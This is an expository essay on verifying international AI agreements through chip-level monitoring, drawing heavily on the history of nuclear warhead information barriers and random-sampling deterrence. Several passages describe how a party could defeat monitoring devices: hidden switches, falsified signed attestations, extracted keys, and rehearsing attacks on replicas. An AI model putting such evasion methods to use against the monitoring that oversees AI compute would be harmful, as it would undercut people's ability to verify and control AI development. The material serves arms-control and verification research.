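# Designing AI-chip verification that rival states can both trust

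## What it means for two rival states to trust the same device

AI-chip verification is a proposed form of arms control for artificial intelligence. States that agreed to limit how they build or use AI would check on each other by gathering evidence about the specialized chips that large AI systems run on. Chips are easier to watch than data or algorithms, which anyone can copy. Advanced AI needs large physical installations, and one company, TSMC, makes about 90 percent of the most advanced chips, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues from the research institute RAND, concludes that states could eventually verify rules on large-scale AI, but that many of the necessary technologies have yet to be built and stress-tested.

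In a simple version of such a deal, Washington and Beijing agree that neither country will put an AI model into service until it has passed a shared set of safety tests. A device on the cables of a Chinese data center records what goes in and out and sends a short coded summary to Washington. An identical device in an American data center reports to Beijing. Building one need not be expensive. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) specifies a very similar device and estimates that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration version in roughly a few months. The first difficulty is deciding who makes the devices. If each government builds the device whose reports it will receive, each ends up with a foreign machine connected to some of its most valuable computers. If each builds the device installed in its own country,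 each has to rely on reports from equipment made by the government it is checking. A neutral manufacturer would help only if each government believed that the other had not compromised it.

In the literature, the prover is the party that owns the hardware and wants to show that it is keeping the rules, and the verifier is the party that distrusts the prover and wants proof. In the example, each government is prover at home and verifier abroad. Harack, Trager and colleagues expect some agreements to require this double role, according to their Oxford report, *Verification for International AI Governance*. The double role gives both sides a modest reason to want a fair design, because any trick a state could hide in the device it sends abroad could also be hidden in the device it receives.

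### How a device makes a claim that others can check

An AI chip is a processor specialized for the arithmetic of AI models. Most AI chips descend from graphics processors, and they far outperform general-purpose processors at this work. An AI chip depends on firmware, the low-level software that runs its basic functions. The maker can usually update the firmware after the chip has left the factory, which can change how the chip behaves.

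A hash is a short string of characters that a program computes from a piece of data. The same data always give the same hash, but someone who sees only the hash cannot in practice recover the data or find different data that match it. A prover can therefore commit to its records without disclosing them by handing over their hash today. Months later, the verifier picks a few records, the prover reveals them in an agreed secure setting, and a new hash shows whether they are the same records. Harack and colleagues note that revealing a very small fraction of the records lets the verifier check a far larger set.

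A digital signature ties data to the holder of a secret private key. Only that key can produce a valid signature on the data. The signer gives out a matching public key, and anyone who has it can check the signature.

Attestation is a signed statement by a device about its identity, its software or the work it has run. A chip that can attest contains a root of trust, a small protected component that usually holds a private key and on which every later check depends. When the chip starts, the root of trust hashes the firmware, signs the hash and sends it to the verifier, who compares it with the hash of the version that both sides approved. A related feature, secure boot, prevents the chip from running unapproved system software. Baker and colleagues outline how software locked in this way could then sign certificates for individual jobs, stating, for instance, that a particular model was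 produced from particular code and data.

A valid signature proves only that something holding the key signed the statement. If the prover has extracted the key, or the manufacturer kept a copy, either could sign a false statement and the signature would still be valid. Harack and colleagues regard cryptographic claims as at least as reliable in practice as physical ones, but the hardware around the cryptography has a worse record. Baker and colleagues cite an Intel report of 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's roots of trust and related security features.

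### Truth, secrecy and control

Both governments will accept the device in the Chinese data center only if it gives three assurances. Washington, as verifier, needs to know that the device's reports are true. Beijing, as prover, needs to know that the device won't leak its secrets, including its AI models, code and customers' data. Beijing also needs to know that nobody can use the device to disable its chips or take them over. A design can provide any two of these assurances and fail to provide the third.

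Suppose Beijing builds the device and lets it send one hash an hour over a line that Beijing monitors. This keeps secrets from getting out and commands from getting in. But because Beijing wrote the firmware and holds the signing key, it can have the device send hashes of invented records, whatever the chips are doing.

Suppose Washington builds the device, and it copies all the traffic through a passive fiber splitter, a piece of fused glass that sends part of the light down a second strand. Washington can trust the copy, and the splitter has no switch that could stop the chips. But the copy contains everything Beijing wanted to protect.

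A licensing scheme can satisfy truth and secrecy but still fail on control. In such a scheme, the chips sign accurate certificates of their work and disclose nothing else, but they throttle their own performance unless the verifier periodically confirms that they are in compliance. Baker and colleagues describe a similar mechanism. If the US government were the verifier, it could cripple a Chinese data center by withholding confirmation.

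Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, consider addressing the twin problem by letting each bloc build the equipment that governs the other's chips. They find this promising for the tamper-resistant enclosure around the chips, because the bloc that builds it wants it to be strong, and the host can keep the builder away from what is inside. They doubt that it would work for the processor that applies the rules, because a deliberate flaw in its licensing function might let one bloc restrict the other's chips in unexpected ways.

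Most inspections involve a conflict between establishing the truth and protecting secrets, which Harack and colleagues discuss as the transparency-security tradeoff. They note that Saddam Hussein kept obstructing UN weapons inspectors because he feared inspections would expose his security apparatus to powers that might then attack his regime. Nuclear researchers tried to avoid this tradeoff with information barriers, devices that measure something secret and release only an agreed answer. Control of the device probably matters more for AI chips than it did for warheads, because inspectors can take a detector home with them, while a device wired into a data center stays there.

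### Behavior, maker and later use

Governments can misunderstand each other about a device because they mean different things by trust. One may mean that the device meets its specification. Inspection and testing can provide some evidence of this, but Harack and colleagues judge it infeasible to verify the entire structure of a finished chip made with the most advanced manufacturing process, and add that any technique that could do so would destroy the chip.

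A state that cannot check how a device behaves falls back on trusting its maker. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, treats any chip-based device as untrusted unless the party relying on it fabricated and assembled it at home, whatever inspectors have found. This strict rule seems justified because inspecting modern silicon can rule out so little.

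A prover may also worry about how the verifier will use the device in five years. In Cankaya's design, the prover keeps detailed records, and the verifier can call up random samples of them long afterwards and check them against new rules by changing only the screening software. This helps the verifier, because a cheating prover has to evade programs that nobody has written yet. But the prover may realise that the device it accepted for one check could be used for almost any other. The draft partly addresses this, since the secure hardware could block any screening program not signed by both sides. Existing export controls can add to the suspicion. The UN Scientific Advisory Board observes that chips are contested as a point of control partly because some countries already restrict their export. A host may refuse a device because of who first wanted it and why, even if it works exactly as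 specified and its maker has a clean record.

### Observing and blocking

A function in or beside a chip that reports on or limits the chip's use is usually called a hardware-enabled mechanism. Some of these mechanisms only observe and leave any response to governments, while others also block uses that the rules forbid. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a "guarantee processor" that shares a tamper-proof enclosure with the AI chip, verifies claims about how the chip is used, and enforces limits on that use.

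Verifiers have a good reason to want devices that can block chips from running. A device that only observes covers just the data centers where someone has installed it, so it can't detect activity in a secret one. Chips that need a license to run would be of little use in a secret data center too. Baker and colleagues count this in favor of what they call compliance-locked chips, but warn that a built-in enforcement function raises the risk of adversarial use. One remedy they mention is to require several parties to approve any enforcement action. Another is to have a small, known set of the prover's own chips approve license requests while the verifier monitors all communication with those chips. The verifier then learns of every license but has no power to refuse one. A saboteur could still cut off the prover's licenses by destroying the approving chips, so Baker and colleagues suggest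 keeping spares in highly secure locations.

A device meant to gather evidence can also take control away from the prover. The gateway that Cankaya and colleagues specify has this purpose, but it takes in every packet of data that enters or leaves the data center, rewrites parts of it and sends it on. If the gateway failed, or if someone made it fail, the traffic would presumably stop. A passive splitter on the same cable carries no such risk, so a prover worried about control should check how a device is wired before considering its stated purpose.

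### One chip for both sides, or one device each

A mutually trusted chip is a processor that prover and verifier both rely on. Only one side relies on a unilaterally trusted device, usually because that side made it. If Washington and Beijing had a mutually trusted chip, they could put one in each data center and both believe its reports.

Cankaya advises researchers to give this goal very low priority and proposes cross-checks between unilaterally trusted devices instead. In the running example, the American-made device in China hashes the traffic. A splitter on its outgoing fiber gives Beijing an exact copy of what leaves, and Beijing recomputes the hashes from its own records to check whether the device sent anything else. Both governments rely on the glass, which their inspectors can examine under a microscope, and on continuous physical monitoring of the site, but neither relies on the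 other's electronics.

Experts disagree widely about the harder goal of a mutually trusted chip. Aarne and Petrie think states could get a very high degree of assurance, given enough time, by designing the chip jointly, justifying every choice, and closely overseeing production. The UN Scientific Advisory Board reports expert estimates for hardware-enabled verification between states that range from an optimistic two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility". Given this disagreement, a design that doesn't need a mutually trusted chip is appealing, even if it requires duplicated equipment.

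### The opponent that designers assume

How secure the system has to be depends on who might attack it. Cankaya assumes the worst case, in which the prover and the verifier are each a government colluding with all its domestic companies, and both have the most advanced cyberattack capabilities in the world. Under that assumption, the United States can't rely on a Chinese firm's audit of a Chinese data center, nor can China rely on an American chipmaker's assurances. Companies do disagree with their governments, and employees do leak information, but designers don't rely on either because a system that withstands the worst case should also withstand milder ones.

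Taken alone, the assumption would seem to demand perfect security everywhere. An idea from cryptography relaxes it. Cryptographers had typically modeled a corrupt party either as semi-honest, meaning that it follows the protocol, or as malicious, meaning that it may do anything. Aumann and Lindell (2010), in *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, developed a model of a covert adversary, who is willing to cheat but only if unlikely to be caught. Protocols in this model guarantee some minimum chance of catching a cheat, which Nargis and Hasan, in *Covert Adaptive Adversary Model*, call the deterrence factor. *SoK* (2019), a survey of game-theoretic models of security for cryptocurrencies, compares the idea to adding a punishment to a rational player's payoff. Cankaya carries it over to treaties as a rule of thumb. If p is the chance of detection, C the cost of being caught and G the expected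 gain from cheating, deterrence holds when

p × C > G

Random sampling raises p, the probability of exposing a cheating prover, with little effort. If the prover has falsified a fraction f of its records and the verifier checks k of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is 1 − (1 − f)^k. Cankaya and colleagues consider a case in which one record in a thousand is false. Checking 3,200 records exposes the prover with 96 percent probability, no matter how many records exist in total, so the loss from exposure has to exceed the gain from cheating by only about 4 percent to deter it. With 100 checks, the probability falls to roughly 10 percent, and the loss would have to be more than ten times the gain.

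Each term in the rule can shift in favor of cheating. A state can rehearse an attack in secret on a replica of the equipment, as Cankaya concedes, and attempt it only once it works reliably, which lowers p. A failed check may look the same whether a cosmic ray flipped a bit or a state committed fraud, and a cheat who can plausibly blame a malfunction faces a smaller C. A government that believed one hidden training run would decide the contest might think G larger than any penalty its rival could impose.

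The covert model fits false reports and quiet theft, where the cheater wants to stay hidden. It fits the prover's fear of losing control of its chips much less well. A government that shuts down its rival's data centers at the start of a war acts openly and has little left to lose from exposure. A high chance of detection would do little to deter it, so the prover has reason to insist on a device that physically cannot stop its chips.

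## Information barriers in nuclear warhead verification

Nuclear weapons laboratories have worked since the 1990s on devices that two rival states could both rely on. They call the state that owns the weapons the host and the party that checks them the inspector. In AI-chip verification, the equivalent roles are prover and verifier. Host and inspector disagree over truth and secrecy much as Beijing and Washington would over a data center. They have less reason to disagree over control, because a radiation detector can't switch a warhead off.

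Existing treaties have avoided the hardest part of verification, which is confirming individual warheads. The United States and Russia mainly check delivery vehicles, such as missiles, and count warheads indirectly through the vehicles that carry them (Yan and Glaser, *Nuclear Warhead Verification*, 2015). This approach does not cover warheads in storage. Nonstrategic warheads, which are meant for shorter-range use, are not formally verified at all (*Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads*, 2025). If a future treaty capped the total number of warheads, inspectors would have to confirm individual ones, usually sealed in containers.

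If an inspector cannot look inside a container, a state could present a canister of scrap plutonium for dismantlement and keep the real warhead. Measuring the radiation that escapes from the container would help expose the decoy, but measuring a real warhead this way would also reveal information about what it is made of and how much material it uses. Mykkeltveit (2012), writing for the Norwegian research institute NORSAR, points out that unrestricted access to a warhead, even if the host were willing to grant it, would breach obligations under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) as well as reveal national secrets.

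The measurement is fairly routine. Inspectors already use gamma-ray and neutron detectors on nuclear waste and spent fuel, where both parties can read all the results. In *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*, MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012) write that the main difficulty in warhead verification is that the inspector must check the host's declaration "without observing any sensitive information".

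### From the detector to a green light

*Authentication Procedures* (Kouzes, Bratcher and colleagues, 2001) defines an information barrier as the technology and procedures that keep the host's classified information from the inspector during a joint inspection, while increasing confidence that the host's declarations are accurate. The AVNG, which a Russian weapons laboratory built in the 2000s to check plutonium, illustrates how one works.

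Operators load a sealed canister into a measuring chamber inside a room shielded against radio signals. A germanium detector records the energy spectrum of the gamma rays from the canister. Each isotope emits gamma rays at characteristic energies, so the spectrum shows whether plutonium is present and the proportions of its isotopes. A second instrument, a neutron multiplicity counter, picks out neutrons that arrive in bursts, as they do when a single nucleus splits. Most of these come from plutonium-240, so the count gives an estimate of how much of that isotope the canister holds.

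Finding the total mass of plutonium takes both instruments. If the neutron count implies a mass m of plutonium-240, and the gamma spectrum implies that this isotope makes up a fraction f of the plutonium, then

total plutonium mass = m / f

The neutron count alone could give a false impression of how much plutonium is present. One kilogram of plutonium that is 17.2 percent plutonium-240 contains 172 grams of the isotope, while two kilograms at 6.6 percent contain only 132 grams, so the one-kilogram lump would appear larger from its neutrons.

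The results up to this point may be secret. A threshold analyzer compares each one with a limit both sides have agreed on and outputs a yes or a no. *The Attribute Measurement Technique* (2010) describes how these outputs then pass through a data barrier, which lets only unclassified signals reach the display. The inspector sees a row of red and green lights. On the AVNG, three green lights mean that the canister contains plutonium, that there is more than 2 kilograms of it, and that its ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 is below 0.1, which marks it as weapons-grade.

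Secrets can also leak through channels other than the display, such as the radio signals and sound that cables and circuits give off. Tolk (2007), in *Authentication and Certification Approaches for Information Barriers*, warns that even the duration of a measurement can reveal information, because a short counting time suggests a strong source. MacArthur (2000), in *Information Barriers*, recommends several moderately strong layers of protection instead of one very strong layer, so that no single failure releases anything secret.

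MacArthur and his co-authors note that a barrier that is very good at protecting the host's secrets is also very good at hiding from the inspector any evidence that could confirm the host's declaration. A green light might mean that the detectors found weapons-grade plutonium, or that someone wired the light to turn green every time. Designers therefore add an open mode for objects that hold no secrets, which lets the inspector see the full spectrum and check it against the lights. This check is useful evidence only if the device works the same way when the screen is off and a real warhead is in the chamber.

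### Authentication and host certification

Kouzes and colleagues define authentication as the process by which the inspector gains "appropriate confidence" that the information a monitoring system reports accurately reflects the true state of the item. The inspector has to establish that the system's design is correct, that the builders followed it, that the finished system works as designed, and that it contains no hidden features that would let a false item pass. Host certification, usually shortened to "certification" in the nuclear literature, is the process by which the host assures itself that the system will not divulge classified information about the item and that it meets the host's other requirements for operating in its facility. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses different vocabulary, applying "authentication" to checks on data and "vulnerability assessment" to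 checks on equipment.

Hidden features are the hardest part of authentication. Suppose the host has built a device that turns every light green if an operator closes the chamber door twice. The inspector could test it on a hundred known samples and get the correct answer every time. Tolk calls this a hidden switch and says that performance testing will not detect one. Geelhood (2001) allows one exception, a test in which the host is forced to supply the trigger signal, but a cheating host would be unlikely to reveal it voluntarily. He concludes that authentication requires all of the system's hardware and software to be completely open.

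The inspector therefore wants to take the device apart. But someone who can take it apart can also add a small memory chip or a transmitter, so the host will want to examine it again before it goes near a warhead. During that examination the host could put in a hidden switch, so the inspector has reason to ask for the device back. Each side can be sure of the device only if it was the last to handle it in private. In the slides for their paper, MacArthur and colleagues ask "Who gets it last?" and note that both parties can't be last.

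Letting the inspector dismantle the device after the inspection would not solve this, because a device that has measured a warhead may still hold secret data. Tolk therefore rules out taking it to the inspector's laboratory. MacArthur and colleagues propose instead that the host certify several identical copies, from which the inspector randomly picks one to use and another to take home and dismantle.

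When the two demands conflict, the host usually has the advantage. The equipment has to satisfy the safety, environmental and security rules of the host's own nuclear site, so Luke (2010), in *AVNG as a Test Case for Cooperative Design*, assumes that the host will provide it even when the two sides develop it together. The host also insists on total confidence in certification, while the inspector settles for "appropriate" confidence in authentication. MacArthur and colleagues argue that the imbalance is smaller than it looks, because either side can veto a design and because states usually take turns as host and inspector. But they consider only cases where both sides are committed to the agreement. This excludes much of the difficulty, since an inspector needs authentication mainly against a host that is not committed. AI-chip verification is much harder if designers assume, as Cankaya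 does, that the prover means to cheat.

### Thresholds and templates

An information barrier can release the result of one of two kinds of test. The attribute method, which the AVNG uses, checks whether an object meets agreed thresholds. The template method checks whether the object's radiation matches that of a reference warhead.

In the attribute method, the host hides the measured values but both sides know the thresholds, so the host must agree to thresholds that reveal nothing secret. For a demonstration in 2000, American scientists set the threshold for plutonium mass at 500 grams, because the United States had already disclosed that every plutonium-bearing core in its weapons contains at least that much. Even discussing which quantities are sensitive can be delicate. Luke recounts that the AVNG's designers presumed that all three attributes needed protection, so Russia did not have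 to analyze what each might reveal. The Americans would not have been allowed to see that analysis.

Attribute checks are weak because objects other than warheads can pass them. When the AVNG's builders tested it on a 3.5-kilogram plutonium reference source, which another Russian plant had produced for such tests, it correctly showed three green lights. A cheat with spare weapons-grade plutonium could presumably get the same result. Luke concedes that the approach has limitations but considers it "relatively adequate" for building confidence. Checking more attributes, such as whether the plutonium is symmetrical, rules out more decoys but gives the host more to protect. The readings are also harder to interpret when the inspector doesn't know how the object is put together, because material around the plutonium can absorb some of the radiation. In *Measurement Techniques for Warhead Authentication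 with Attributes*, Göttsche and Kirchner (2014) survey the available techniques and, as a main test, ask whether each can correctly characterize such partly unknown objects.

A template system only needs to find that two measurements are similar, without interpreting the physics. *Physical Public Templates for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Glaser, Barak and colleagues, 2020) describes the best-known example, the Trusted Radiation Identification System from Sandia National Laboratories. The system sorts gamma rays into 16 energy ranges and compares the 16 resulting numbers with those of the reference. Staff at Pantex, the American plant that assembles and dismantles warheads, have used an earlier version since 1994 to confirm the identity of plutonium cores in storage containers. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) counted the Radiation Identification System among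 the most technically mature systems and the former leading candidates for monitoring warhead dismantlement.

The template is a measurement of a warhead, so the host has to keep it secret along with every later reading. MacArthur and colleagues want a measuring system to contain no secret information when it is switched off. An attribute system can meet that requirement, but a template has to be stored somewhere between inspections. The host will not let the inspector keep it, and the inspector will not want the host to be able to change it.

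The inspector also has to believe that the reference warhead is genuine. If the host supplied a decoy as the reference, every later decoy of the same type would match it. The parties could take the reference from a missile in service, on the reasoning that a state is unlikely to have deployed a fake, or they could put the reference through an attribute test first. Either remedy lets the inspector focus on one warhead and check the rest by comparison, which seems a real advantage for a treaty covering thousands of warheads. It is less clear what the parties should do when a warhead fails to match but the host insists it is real, since the barrier hides the reason for the mismatch.

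### The Trilateral Initiative, 1996–2002

The United States, Russia and the IAEA launched the Trilateral Initiative in September 1996. Its purpose, according to the IAEA (2001), was to develop a new system for verifying fissile material that the two countries had released from their defense programs. Some of the material was still in classified shapes and compositions, though the objects were not complete warheads. Shea explains in *The Trilateral Initiative* that the two countries wanted to submit such material to monitoring irreversibly and indefinitely, and that the IAEA's normal safeguards did not suit this task.

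The participants settled on the attribute method. *AVNG System Objectives and Concept* (2010) lists the three properties they chose: whether plutonium was present, whether it was weapons-grade and whether its mass exceeded a threshold. In June 1999, an audience from all three parties watched a demonstration of an attribute system with an information barrier. Their experts then drew up shared technical requirements for the AVNG, and the parties drafted a model legal agreement under which the IAEA could have carried out the inspections.

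New administrations then came to power in Washington and Moscow, and by the time of the IAEA's General Conference in 2002 they had decided to end the initiative. *Results and Lessons from the Trilateral Initiative*, published by the Vienna research center VCDNP, reports that Laura Rockwood, a former IAEA lawyer, considered the work to have demonstrated that the agency could verify even classified material without access to sensitive information. Her claim is about feasibility, but the initiative ended before the IAEA, the intended inspector, had to decide whether to accept a green light as evidence about real weapons material.

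### Los Alamos, August 2000

The United States meanwhile built its own attribute system and showed it to a Russian delegation at Los Alamos National Laboratory on August 16, 2000. The system measured a real weapon component, a plutonium core or "pit". According to *The Fissile Material Transparency Technology Demonstration (FMTTD)*, it tested six attributes: the presence of plutonium, isotopic ratio, threshold mass, absence of oxide, plutonium age and symmetry.

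The Americans wanted to demonstrate that the system could measure a classified component without revealing its secrets, and to convince the Russians that an inspector could fully authenticate such a system. They began in open mode with two unclassified samples, an asymmetric stack of plutonium plates and 1.5 kilograms of plutonium oxide. They then switched to secure mode and measured the pit. Afterwards the Russians chose the oxide sample, and the Americans measured it again in secure mode to show that the lights had not changed. They also demonstrated that the system shut down when someone tried to breach the barrier, and once it was off they invited the Russians to look at the equipment up close.

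The system reported that the pit had the declared characteristics, and the Americans judged that they had released no classified information. This was a good test of host certification, because a real secret was at stake and the host accepted the risk, but it was a much weaker test of authentication. MacArthur and colleagues class the project as "host-driven", meaning that the host designs, builds and certifies the system, and the inspector then gets an often very constrained opportunity to authenticate it. Remeasuring the oxide was a sensible check on whether the two modes agreed, but a hidden switch could have been off for the oxide and on for the pit. The Russian delegation saw that authentication might be possible but did not carry it out.

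### Sarov, June 2009

Work on the AVNG continued after the Trilateral Initiative ended. The United States, Russia and the IAEA took part in the initial design, the United States paid for the final system, and the Russian nuclear weapons institute VNIIEF built it at Sarov (Smith and MacArthur, *AVNG*, 2019). The Russians demonstrated it there over three days in June 2009.

The AVNG's designers tried to prevent a hidden switch from making the machine treat secret objects differently. *AVNG Authentication Features* (Thron, MacArthur and colleagues, 2010) describes a system with two computers. The measurement computer takes the readings, and the control computer receives signals from sensors that detect whether the canister is of the classified or unclassified type. Information can pass from the measurement computer to the control computer but not back, so the measurement computer cannot determine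 whether the object is secret. This protection works only if the builders wired the machine as the diagram shows.

The American observers could not watch the demonstration in person because the AVNG was in a secure area. They sat in a conference room elsewhere on the site with a telephone. Each morning the Russians ran the tests and filmed them continuously, and each afternoon the Americans watched the film with Russian experts on hand. *AVNG System Demonstration* (Kondratov, Livke and colleagues, 2010) describes how the observers checked that the film was from that morning. They gave the Russians unpredictable objects, such as an airline baggage tag, and looked for them in the film. They also telephoned at times of their own choosing to ask the operators to smile and wave at the camera.

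The test objects were certified pieces of plutonium of different sizes and compositions, plus an "imitator" that emitted neutrons and gamma rays but contained no plutonium. The lights were correct every time. Grooves in the canisters marked the contents as unclassified for the AVNG. On the third day, the operators measured a one-kilogram source in open mode, filled in the groove so that the AVNG would treat the source as classified, and measured it again in secure mode. They also opened a door in the middle of a secure measurement, cut the power and pressed the emergency stop. The observers had them try to calibrate the system with an empty container, and the calibration failed, as it should have.

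These checks were ingenious, but they mostly established that the film was authentic. The observers could choose one of the plutonium sources, which made a pre-arranged sequence of lights less likely, but the operators knew the choice before they loaded the machine. MacArthur and colleagues later wrote that they found it difficult to imagine any way to put a test source into such a system without the host knowing which one it was. The observers also depended on the host for the sources themselves, which a Russian plant made and Russian authorities certified, although the Americans analyzed the measurement data and confirmed that they agreed with the certificates. The groove only simulated secrecy, since the AVNG, unlike the system at Los Alamos, measured no actual weapon component at the demonstration.

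Thron and colleagues claim that the demonstration "increased" the American observers' confidence, but add that authenticating such a system will generally not produce absolute confidence. Luke, who worked at Lawrence Livermore, another American weapons laboratory, calls the joint measurements on plutonium standards "not the ideal solution". He still concludes that adversaries can design a measuring system together if they are willing to do a great deal of work. The teams met twice a year in the early stages and held monthly calls. MacArthur and colleagues describe the project more cautiously, as an exploration of some of the issues in joint development rather than a true case of it.

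### The UK-Norway Initiative

Britain and Norway instead developed an information barrier without using secret information. At the 2005 NPT review conference, Britain offered to work with other countries. The two governments made contact in 2006 and research began in 2007, according to a presentation by the UK-Norway Initiative (2012). A joint team designed the barrier from the start, using cobalt-60, a common radioactive isotope, as a stand-in for weapons material, according to the UK government. Engineers from a state without nuclear weapons could then discuss every technical problem freely with engineers from a state that has them.

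The British-Norwegian team tested two prototypes in June 2009 at a mock dismantlement facility in Norway. The two countries reversed their real roles, with Norway playing a nuclear-armed host and Britain playing an inspector from a country without nuclear weapons. The UK-Norway Initiative (2010) calls the exercise the information barrier's first field test.

With joint design, neither side has to accept the other's finished product. But the UK-Norway exercise hardly tested either side's trust, because the two countries are allies, the object held no secret, and neither government had anything to gain from a hidden switch. It is also unclear whether the inspecting side was ever fully satisfied. The UK government wrote that both parties would need "full trust and confidence" in the barrier, and *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) reports that work on the device continued throughout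 2010–2015.

### Why no treaty has used one

No treaty has yet relied on an information barrier to confirm a warhead. American staff have been matching plutonium cores at Pantex since 1994, so the measuring technology can hardly be the main obstacle. But at Pantex the United States is checking its own property with its own equipment and has nobody else to convince. Governments have also not pushed for warhead confirmation, because they have so far preferred to count missiles and bombers.

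Luke thought states should do most new work unilaterally until they had defined a specific agreement, because a barrier has to fit the measurements and secrets involved. But one of his main lessons from the AVNG was that the project took much too long, partly because of budgets and policymakers, and that staff turnover delayed it further. About eight years passed between the shared technical requirements of 2001 and the demonstration at Sarov. If states waited for a treaty before they began joint design, and joint design took that long again, the treaty's first years would pass without the device it depended on.

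## How warhead inspectors tried to make electronics trustworthy, and what carries over to AI chips

A host that builds an inspection device can rig it, and an inspector who takes the device apart can plant something inside, so each side wants to be the last to handle it. Researchers have tried four solutions: letting the inspector choose devices at random, having both sides design the device together, building it from parts too simple to hide much, and measuring objects so that no device ever holds the secret.

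### Choosing devices at random

If the host supplies many identical devices and the inspector chooses which to use and which to take home and dismantle, the host has to build them all before it knows where each will go. The inspector is certain to take home a rigged device if the host rigs them all, and if the host rigs only a few, it has to hope that the inspector dismantles others.

Suppose the host supplies 100 devices, 5 of them altered, and the inspector dismantles 20 at random. The chance that all 5 altered devices are among the 80 the inspector leaves alone is

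80/100 × 79/99 × 78/98 × 77/97 × 76/96 ≈ 0.32

This assumes that the examiners recognize every altered device they examine. If they recognize one only half the time, the chance of missing every altered device rises to about 0.59. Even with perfect examiners, the inspector would have to dismantle 45 of the 100 devices to bring that chance below 5 percent.

The figure of 0.59 is correct only if the examinations are independent, which is probably too optimistic an assumption. If all five devices carry the same alteration, examiners who can't see it in one are unlikely to see it in the others. If examiners have an even chance of knowing what to look for, the host escapes detection with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.32, or 0.66. Dismantling more devices could never bring that probability below 0.5. Random selection makes it risky to use an alteration that examiners can find, but it doesn't improve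 their ability to find one.

Cheating is also harder for the host because a warhead inspection may need only one device. If the inspector picks that device at random too, the chance that it is one of the altered ones is only 5 percent, and the chance that it is altered and the inspector also fails to dismantle any of the other four altered ones is about 2 percent. For a single inspection, random selection works much better than one would expect from the figure of 0.32.

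The chosen device also has to stay unaltered until the inspector uses it, so the parties would need to guard or seal it. *Security Theater in Future Arms Control Regimes*, written by specialists in finding security flaws, singles out tamper-indicating seals and information barriers as being at particular risk of becoming "security theater", the security expert Bruce Schneier's term for phony measures that make people feel safer.

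### Designing the device together

The British and Norwegian engineers who designed an information barrier together also published the software and circuit diagrams for their second prototype, which measured the ratio of two plutonium isotopes. *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019) reports that both are freely available, so anyone can search them for flaws.

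Even if both sides design an inspection device together, someone still has to build and store it. *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2012) points out that the inspector has to authenticate a jointly developed system at the start of every inspection, because the host will most likely have had it beforehand. The inspector therefore needs a method besides joint design, such as random selection, to check that the device in the room matches the agreed design.

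Joint design does not reduce the number of parts both sides have to trust. The American system at Los Alamos used four computers to collect data and a fifth to combine the results. A successor ran on a version of Windows XP. Two governments could agree on the entire design of such a machine and still depend on commercial processors and software that neither had fully examined.

### Old and simple processors

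Researchers at Princeton University tried to reduce how much of the machine had to be trusted. In 2015 they built the Information Barrier Experimental, which compares an object's gamma rays with those of a reference object. It consists of little more than a detector, the detector's power supply and a Red Pitaya, a small commercial circuit board that digitizes signals very quickly. In *Disarmament Hacking 2.0* (2021), Kütt and Glaser argue for using this board as a common platform for many kinds of inspection, so that experts could test one set of hardware and software intensively. They acknowledge that the board's circuit and processor are proprietary, though much of its software is open.

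For their next device, they went back to the 1970s. The MOS 6502 is a processor from early home computers, with 4,237 transistors, the tiny switches that make up a chip. Kütt and Glaser put one to work in an Apple IIe, with a standard radiation detector and two expansion cards of their own design. The computer sorts gamma rays into 12 broad energy ranges and compares the counts with a stored template using a chi-squared test:

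χ² = Σ (Mᵢ − Tᵢ)² / Tᵢ

Here Mᵢ is the count measured in range i, and Tᵢ is the template's count for the same range. A low total means the two objects match. Kütt and Glaser measured a cobalt-60 source 150 times, then added a weak caesium-137 source and measured 150 more times. The chi-squared values clearly separated the two groups. At the count rates they expect in a real inspection, one measurement would take two to three minutes.

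They give two reasons to trust such a machine. Its processor has so little capacity that hiding a back door in the software would be extremely difficult, and it is implausible that an engineer in the 1970s planted a flaw to defeat an inspection device that nobody had yet imagined. The whole program takes up about 4,000 bytes, roughly two pages of text, so an inspector can read every line. This probably matters more than the processor's slowness, since a hidden switch might need only a few instructions, which even a slow processor could run.

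The second reason holds only if the chip is really old. A company still manufactures the 6502, so the parties would have to rule out a modern copy with something added. Hobbyists have photographed the original and rebuilt it transistor by transistor, which gives inspectors an unusually good reference. Kütt and Glaser planned to compare chips with it by x-ray microscopy, or to confirm the parts' age directly, but left both for future work. Philippe and d'Errico (2020) warn in *A physical unclonable neutron sensor for nuclear arms control inspections* that an attacker can manipulate hardware below the level of the transistor, so even a matching layout might not rule out tampering. In addition, the expansion cards are new, and one contains a ready-made power module.

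Inspectors worry that the host could rig the machine used to check its warheads. As Glaser put it in Princeton University's *Vintage Apple computer system* (2019), a host that owns the weapon, builds the machine and controls the inspection environment "can design a machine that always gives you a green light". Using an old chip makes the processor easier to check, but the host still controls the inspection environment and could rig the result in other ways.

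### Measuring without recording the secret

In cryptography, a zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Glaser, Barak and Goldston explain the idea with marbles. Alice has two bags that contain the same number of marbles, and she wants to prove this to Bob without revealing the number. For each of ten pairs of buckets, she picks a large random number and puts that many marbles in both buckets. Bob chooses nine pairs and counts the marbles. If the buckets match in all nine, he can be fairly confident that the tenth pair matches too, because if Alice had made one pair unequal, there was only a one-in-ten chance that he would leave it uncounted. Alice then empties one bag into each bucket of the tenth pair, and Bob counts those marbles. If the totals are equal, he knows that the bags held the same number, but he can't work out what it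 was because he never knew how many marbles were already in the buckets.

The three researchers developed a version for warheads in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014). A beam of neutrons passes through the warhead and strikes an array of detectors behind it, producing a shadow picture called a radiograph. The detectors contain no electronics and instead hold tiny droplets that turn into visible bubbles when neutrons strike them. Before the inspection, the host secretly exposes the detectors to neutrons so that they already contain the complement of the expected radiograph.

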